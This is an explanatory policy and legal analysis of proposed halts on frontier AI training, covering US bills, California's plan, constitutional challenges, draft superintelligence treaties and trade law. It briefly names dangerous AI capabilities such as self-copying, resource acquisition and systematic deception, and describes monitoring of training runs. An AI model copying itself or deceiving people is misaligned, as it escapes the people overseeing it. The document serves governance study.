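In October Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to block than they are today. On 30 November Amodei published a stronger outline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would require risk assessments before companies train advanced models, allow the government to block unsafe ones,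 and possibly make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied that laws were better than blog posts and that he and Sanders had a bill.

### Federal attempts to override state law

If Congress did not impose a halt, a state could impose its own unless federal law had removed its power to do so. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject, which lawyers call preemption. It has considered doing this for AI several times since 2025, mostly for reasons unrelated to a halt.

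| Date | Measure | State laws it would displace | Consequence for a state halt to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House version of Trump's budget bill | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years | Unenforceable until 2035 |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | None by itself | Possible federal lawsuit |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Blocked |
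| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Arguably still allowed |
| November and December 2026 | The three current proposals | At most, weaker laws | Allowed, unless it conflicts with a federal duty |

The first attempt failed when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Trump then issued an executive order that described state AI laws as "cumbersome" and "onerous", according to the National Law Review, and told the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. Lieu's office responded that "only Congress can establish a national framework that preempts state laws". That is generally correct, because a president can send lawyers to argue that a state law is invalid but cannot cancel it.

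The June draft from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have mattered most for a moratorium. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but kept general law and the states' authority over activities at or after deployment. The draft would have blocked a state freeze on training, but a state ban on releasing a dangerous model might have survived.

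Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Supporters argued that developers need one set of rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the draft, praised "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. This is a reasonable argument for reducing paperwork, since filing three incident reports on three deadlines doesn't make a model proportionally safer. It is a weaker argument against a state halt, because one state's freeze doesn't require developers to follow conflicting rules elsewhere.

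In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful on balance as written.

By November his side had largely prevailed. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, and the SAFE sponsors describe their bill as "a floor – not a ceiling". Hashim and colleagues call it a remarkable shift that none of the three proposals includes preemption. However, the Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers had still not agreed whether federal restrictions should override state ones.

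### California's plan

This matters most in California, because so many frontier developers work there. In the autumn, the state government published recommendations that would fill several of the gaps in SB 53. Under them, the state could order a company to shut down a model when danger was imminent and the company was not already acting. State-licensed evaluators would check every large frontier developer, and if a company could not prove that it was following the rules, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did.

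The plan also deals with self-improvement. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. If a company gave 40% of its computing power to automated research and the state set a cap of 10%, the company would have to cut that work by three-quarters or find more computing power for everything else. It could still train a larger model, so the cap is closer to Khanna's demand than to Sanders's, and it adds a specific number that a regulator could check. Wiblin warns that companies might relabel research to avoid the cap.

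All of this is still a recommendation to a legislature that returns on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, has welcomed the report but left the cap out when he listed the parts he supported. A Californian law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. It could take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house voted for that, or about three months after the end of a special session if legislators passed it there by simple majority.

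### Constitutional challenges

Wiblin expects companies to challenge such laws in court on grounds of free speech, due process, and California's reach beyond its borders. The strength of these objections differs between a shutdown order and a freeze on training.

The free-speech argument against limits on AI training is that courts have treated computer code as expression and that language models produce text. Federal courts have blocked state laws on election deepfakes on free-speech grounds. The counterargument is that those laws restricted particular content, while a limit on training applies regardless of what the model would produce. Courts usually give governments more room to regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to its message. A training ban would therefore be much harder to defend if a state adopted it because it disliked chatbots' opinions than if it acted in response to a cyberattack.

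Companies could argue that one state may not regulate a national industry. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. By analogy, California could probably restrict which models companies sell there, and it could more easily regulate training inside the state. It is less clear whether it could order a Californian company to stop a training run in a Texas data centre.

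Due process generally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes someone's property or liberty. An immediate shutdown order would take effect before any hearing. Courts have accepted this in emergencies when a hearing follows promptly, so a well-drafted law should require a prompt hearing. A general moratorium raises less of a problem because legislatures don't have to hold a hearing for each company a general law affects.

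No court has yet applied these precedents to a ban on training frontier models. The pork case, National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, is quite a close analogy, but the speech cases could support either side.

### The case against a halt

Trump dismissed the warnings of catastrophe in September as "a hoax" and said of the contest with China that "whoever wins with AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said industries could "self-regulate" and that hurried regulation would let China win the race, which he called "a threat to every single American". Vice President JD Vance said the companies already have the power to prevent bad outcomes, and told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." The Week quotes all three in *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

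Johnson's point about China is the most serious, because an American statute would not bind Chinese developers. If they continued their work during a long American pause, the United States could lose its lead and some of its influence over how the technology develops. Amodei shares this worry, which is one reason he prefers slowing down to stopping. To address it, the Sanders bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. Someone who mainly fears Chinese power will find Johnson's objection decisive, while someone who thinks the danger comes from the technology itself will find a domestic pause acceptable, since an American model could also cause a disaster.

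Vance is right that a company that decides alone to stop training breaks no American law, as Anthropic showed when it delayed its next model. But competition makes it hard for one company to stop for long. A statute covering all American developers would remove that pressure, at least within the United States.

The administration has not consistently followed its own argument either. It pressed Anthropic and OpenAI over particular models in June, and its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. It seems to object to Congress requiring such things in general.

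That objection matters because Trump can veto a bill. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

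## A ban on superintelligence, draft treaties and existing international law

An American statute would not bind Chinese developers, which was Mike Johnson's main objection to such a law, but a treaty would if China joined it. The best-known call for a ban on superintelligence dates from October 2025, and researchers have drafted agreements to impose such a ban worldwide. Parties to one existing treaty are asked to consider moratoriums, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled that a European moratorium on approving genetically modified crops had breached another treaty.

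### The 2025 statement and the case for it

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released a much shorter text. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is" both of the following:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
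- "strong public buy-in".

The ban could be lifted only if scientists agreed that the technology was safe and the public supported it. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement has collected more than 71,000 signatures, about 5,000 of them through a parallel petition.

Two days later, Vincent Fauchoux of the French law firm DDG wrote in *The “Statement on Superintelligence” by the Future of Life Institute* (2025) that the statement goes far beyond the AI Act, which regulates according to risk and does not generally prohibit developing powerful AI. He is right, though the signatories would hardly object, since they want something the Act does not provide. He took "prohibition" to mean binding law and noted that nobody is responsible for deciding when the two conditions hold. In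 his view, the ban would need an independent scientific body, a democratic procedure for establishing consent, and controls on computing power.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, made the case for an international ban in early 2026. He noted that Demis Hassabis had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, but Hunt saw no sign that companies would stop by themselves. He thought even the leading military powers had reason to agree to a ban, since they could lose control of their own weapons systems. He conceded that it was a difficult time for global agreements, but pointed out that states had reached agreements on nuclear arms in the 1980s and on chemical weapons in the 1990s.

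These precedents have a mixed record. Hunt notes that 98% of the world's nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the United States withdrew from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and neither it nor China ever joined the ban on landmines, which Hunt also cites. A ban on superintelligence would also be harder to define than the ban on chemical weapons, because states already knew what those weapons were.

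Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, bases his case more on how a ban could be enforced. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he argued that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, and that even if one company found out how, another could go ahead without the solution. He thinks states could check each other's compliance because one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds, and because satellites can see the data centres. He warned that this advantage will fade as chips and algorithms improve.

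Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, also rejected Amodei's proposal, writing that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That seems too strong, because a slower pace would give researchers more time to work on control. Even the drafters of the strictest agreement below think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

Miotti's campaign has produced a bill, which Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced on 8 September 2026 with support from several parties. It would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to champion an international ban. More than 70 parliamentarians have asked the prime minister to adopt it. Like the Sanders bill in the United States, it is not yet binding.

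### A ban defined by its result

A month before the statement, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez criticised proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level. Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban by its outcome, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025) argued that a court could establish a breach of such a law only after the catastrophe, when no courts would exist, and that companies and judges would have no rule to apply before then.

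She also worried that companies would exploit vague rules, as multinationals often do when they keep within the letter of tax law while defeating most of its purpose. She argued that society could not risk companies mostly avoiding a ban in this way. She expected legislators to copy the AI Act's list of banned practices, but the Act leaves companies free to build such systems internally and punishes breaches with fines that some companies might treat as a business expense.

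Her first objection applies only partly to the October statement, because its preamble describes superintelligence by what it can do and not by the harm it causes. But a developer would still have trouble obeying the prohibition. A company could start a training run expecting a somewhat better coding assistant and end up with a model that outperforms every human expert. It would have broken the prohibition, but it could not have known that it would when it started the run.

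The obvious reply is that a petition, unlike a statute, can state an aim in about thirty words and leave legislators to write the definitions, as happens with most laws. Hernandez accepts that talk of a ban is useful rhetoric, so she and the campaigners disagree less than it first appears. The Future of Life Institute has also become more specific. *Statement* (2026), which its head, Aguirre, published during September's UN General Assembly, asked every country to license AI systems before companies develop them and again before release. It also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement. A regulator could look for that activity without knowing whether superintelligence would result.

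The two sides still disagree about what a law should measure. Hernandez wants limits based on what a model can do, such as copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or systematically deceive people. She calls caps on computing power blunt and expects companies to find ways around them. But her limits have the same drawback as the Commission's evaluations under the AI Act, since nobody can test a model until it exists.

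Her own examples from nuclear arms control also point towards computing power. She cites 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as thresholds that work. Both are amounts of an ingredient, and inspectors can measure them before anyone builds a bomb. (They are not treaty limits, though. Inspectors use these figures to judge how much missing material would be serious.)

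### How the drafts turn the aim into rules

Most draft treaties on the subject would limit computing power. Miotti's *Taking control*, a policy paper for the first AI safety summit in 2023, proposed banning training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere except in one international laboratory. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) then put the cap into treaty articles. Miotti has since become less ambitious about institutions, and said in September 2026 that he wanted a coalition of strong countries rather than a global regulator.

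The most detailed current version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the agreement's fifteen articles.

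| | Miotti's 2023 draft | The US–China-led draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
| Training under supervision | From 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, under national rules | From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, with approval and monitoring |
| Existing models above the limit | Nobody may possess or use them | People may keep using them |
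| Chips | States report large concentrations | Any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, moves to a monitored site |
| Research | No separate limits, but the thresholds fall as methods improve | Limits on work that advances general AI or defeats monitoring |
| Ending the ban | When a new international agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely | No fixed test; perhaps decades |

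The biggest practical difference between the drafts is how they treat existing models. Miotti's 2023 draft would have required governments to take GPT-4 away from its users, because OpenAI trained it with more than ten times the permitted amount of computing power. The newer draft would let people keep using today's models but would stop developers from training larger ones.

Under the US–China-led draft, a developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first send its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute to a new international body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. The body could ask for data on the model at set points during the run, and pause it if it found something alarming. The body could also allow special projects, for example in medicine.

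The limit on chips prevents developers from avoiding these rules by training in secret. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen running at half speed would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. The owner of an unmonitored cluster this size could therefore get away with a small unreported run but would need years to break the main limit. At larger sites, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. *Article VII* of a similar draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions cameras, measurements of power and heat, and repeating a declared task elsewhere to check that the declaration was accurate.

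Better algorithms would gradually make these limits too loose. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to a third each year. To keep the same level of assurance, inspectors would have to lower the limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of annual improvement ranging from 3 to 60 times. At 60 times, the limit would fall below one chip within a year.

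That is why the agreement would restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of.

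These limits would be harder to defend in US courts than a cap on training, because they restrict what scientists may investigate and share, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. MIRI cites the American doctrine that some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that doctrine is constitutional.

Making the ban clear enough to apply in advance also makes it much broader. The October statement covers only superintelligence, and Miotti says a ban would leave other AI development alone. But a limit of 10^24 FLOP would prevent training another GPT-4, which nobody considers superintelligent. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. A reply to Miotti, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, objects that hampering AI could deprive people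 of tools against other catastrophes, such as vaccines designed quickly for a new virus. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some benefits. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

One article of the draft treaty would conflict with the UN Charter. If other methods failed, it would let members take limited military action against a facility developing superintelligence, even in a country outside the agreement. The Charter forbids the use of force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. It also prevails over any other treaty, so the United States and China could not override it by agreement between themselves. They could ask the Security Council to authorise each action, but any of the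 other three permanent members could veto it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. At the UN in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as direct lines between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of major training runs.

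### A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose France has joined an agreement that limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP, and a company in Lyon plans to train a model with 3 × 10^24. That is three times the treaty's limit but less than a third of the AI Act's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk. Some existing models fall between the two thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with 5 × 10^24.

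France would have to forbid the run. If it lasted 90 days at a steady rate, it would pass 10^24 on day 30, but under the US–China-led draft the company would need approval before it started, and inspectors would have to refuse. The AI Act would not help France stop the run. The model would stay below the threshold for notifying the Commission, and the company could meet every duty in the Act while breaking the treaty.

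The company can comply with both the treaty and the Act by training its model with less than 10^24 FLOP. The treaty's inspectors would monitor the training, and the company would follow the Act's ordinary rules for general-purpose models when it released the model.

France's own position is more difficult. According to the AI Act's first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it authorises them to. Recitals are not binding, and this one refers to systems, not models, but the company could use it to argue that France may not add a national training ban to a European law. France might also lack the power to join the treaty alone, because member states generally cannot make international agreements that affect common EU rules. The safest course would be for the EU to join the treaty and amend the AI Act to include the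 limit.

A model trained outside the treaty area would raise a sharper conflict. Miotti's 2023 draft prohibits use and possession, so France would have to keep it out. But if the model complied with the AI Act, its provider could insist on access to the whole European market. The US–China-led draft mostly avoids this problem for existing models, since it allows people to keep using them.

### The Council of Europe's convention

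One existing treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, mentions a moratorium. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted the convention in May 2024. Under Article 16(4), each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

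A campaigner could cite this as evidence that governments regard a moratorium as a normal legal tool, but it supports little beyond that. A government that assessed the need for a ban and decided against one would have complied. Each government also judges for itself which uses are incompatible, and because the paragraph concerns uses, it fits a ban on AI therapists better than a freeze on training. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, but it would not cover an uneventful training run.

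The convention also binds no one until it enters into force, about three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It was not in force in mid-2025, and it is unclear whether enough states have ratified it since. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it in September 2024, but signing does not make its duties binding. China has not signed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that many researchers consider the convention and similar efforts insufficient because advanced AI still faces less oversight than other high-risk industries.

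### Whether international law already requires states to act

Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong argue that states have a duty to regulate AI that could cause human extinction, even without a new treaty (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). They agree with the campaigners that existing AI laws do not deal with extinction, but argue in four steps that older, more general law fills the gap.

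1. International law contains a precautionary principle. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration provides that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, states must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
2. The principle is no longer confined to the environment. States have applied it to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, so it can cover AI.
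3. It requires action and does not merely permit it. In 2011 judges at the international tribunal for the law of the sea linked precaution to a duty of care. They found that states must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent damage by seabed miners whom they sponsor, even when the evidence of danger is incomplete.
4. Human rights law obliges states to protect life. Read together with precaution, that includes protecting it from a threat whose probability nobody can establish.

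The first step has reasonable support, although Druzin and colleagues fairly cite the evidence against it. In 2006, the WTO panel on genetically modified crops noted that there had been "no authoritative decision by an international court or tribunal" recognising precaution as a general principle. Courts have since moved towards such recognition. In 2024, the law of the sea tribunal advised that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

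The second step is weaker. Some scholars hold that in general international law the principle still applies only to the environment. Most of the strongest examples, including both of the tribunal's opinions, concern marine damage under a treaty about the sea. The opinions are also advisory, so they do not bind states as a judgment would.

The strongest support for the last two steps may be a climate lawsuit. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the rights of older women by failing to regulate greenhouse gas emissions adequately. So a court can find that a government broke human rights law by doing too little to regulate a global danger. But the judges relied on an exceptionally strong scientific consensus about climate change, while Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human existence. The court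 also based its finding on the right to private and family life, not the right to life.

Even if the duty exists, states could meet it without a moratorium. A government could argue that requiring safety tests or liability insurance amounted to reasonable care. Precaution can also count against a halt if more capable AI would prevent other disasters, as the reply to Miotti claims. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, has warned that the principle can forbid both action and inaction. The Rio version partly avoids this problem because it calls only for cost-effective measures, but applying it means weighing the cost of halting AI against a risk that nobody can measure.

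There is also no obvious court that could order the two leading countries, the United States and China, to act. The European Court of Human Rights has no power over either. China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States ratified it on terms that make it hard to use in American courts. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has asked for international red lines on AI, but the Human Rights Council cannot bind states (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The argument is therefore probably more useful to a government that wants to justify a moratorium than to campaigners who want to force one on an unwilling government.

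### A moratorium that breached a treaty

A government that chose a moratorium could break its trade obligations, as the EU did with genetically modified crops. EU law required companies to get approval before selling these crops and set out a procedure for deciding each application. In June 1999 five member states declared that they would try to block all new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labelling and tracing. Approvals stopped, although no legislature had passed a moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers grew these crops, complained to the WTO in 2003.

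The panel ruled in 2006 that a general moratorium had been in place from June 1999 to August 2003 and had breached a WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which requires governments to complete their approval procedures "without undue delay". It also found that six member states' bans on crops the EU had already approved were unlawful because they were not based on proper risk assessments.

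The EU's defence resembled the argument for the 2023 pause letter. The EU said that the science was still developing and its existing legislation was inadequate, so it needed time to write better rules. The panel did not accept these as good reasons to stop deciding on applications, but it allowed that a general halt might sometimes be justified, for example if new evidence raised doubts about all the products at once.

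The comparison with AI is loose. The EU lost because of delay in a procedure that it had set up itself. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe or hold that moratoriums are unlawful in general. The agreement the EU breached deals with dangers such as pests, diseases and contaminated food, and would not normally cover an AI model. Other WTO rules apply to trade in goods and services, with exceptions for measures that protect human life or national security.

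A freeze on domestic training would carry little legal risk under these rules, because it restricts what companies do at home and treats no foreign product worse than a local one. A licensing system for new models would be closer to the European case. If officials left foreign developers' applications undecided for years, other governments could complain, provided the country had promised to open that market to them. Export controls on chips are more open to challenge, because WTO rules generally prohibit restrictions on exporting goods. China brought a complaint against American controls on advanced chips in December 2022, and the United States has defended such controls as a matter of national security.

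A new treaty would not necessarily protect its members against such complaints. In the crops case the EU relied on the Cartagena Protocol, which allows countries to take precautions with genetically modified organisms. The panel held that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because the complaining countries were not parties to it. If members of an AI agreement refused to buy models from a country outside it, or to sell that country chips, a panel might disregard their agreement too. They would then have to rely on the exceptions in trade law. If those did not apply, the WTO could not cancel the ban, but it could authorise the other country to retaliate with tariffs.
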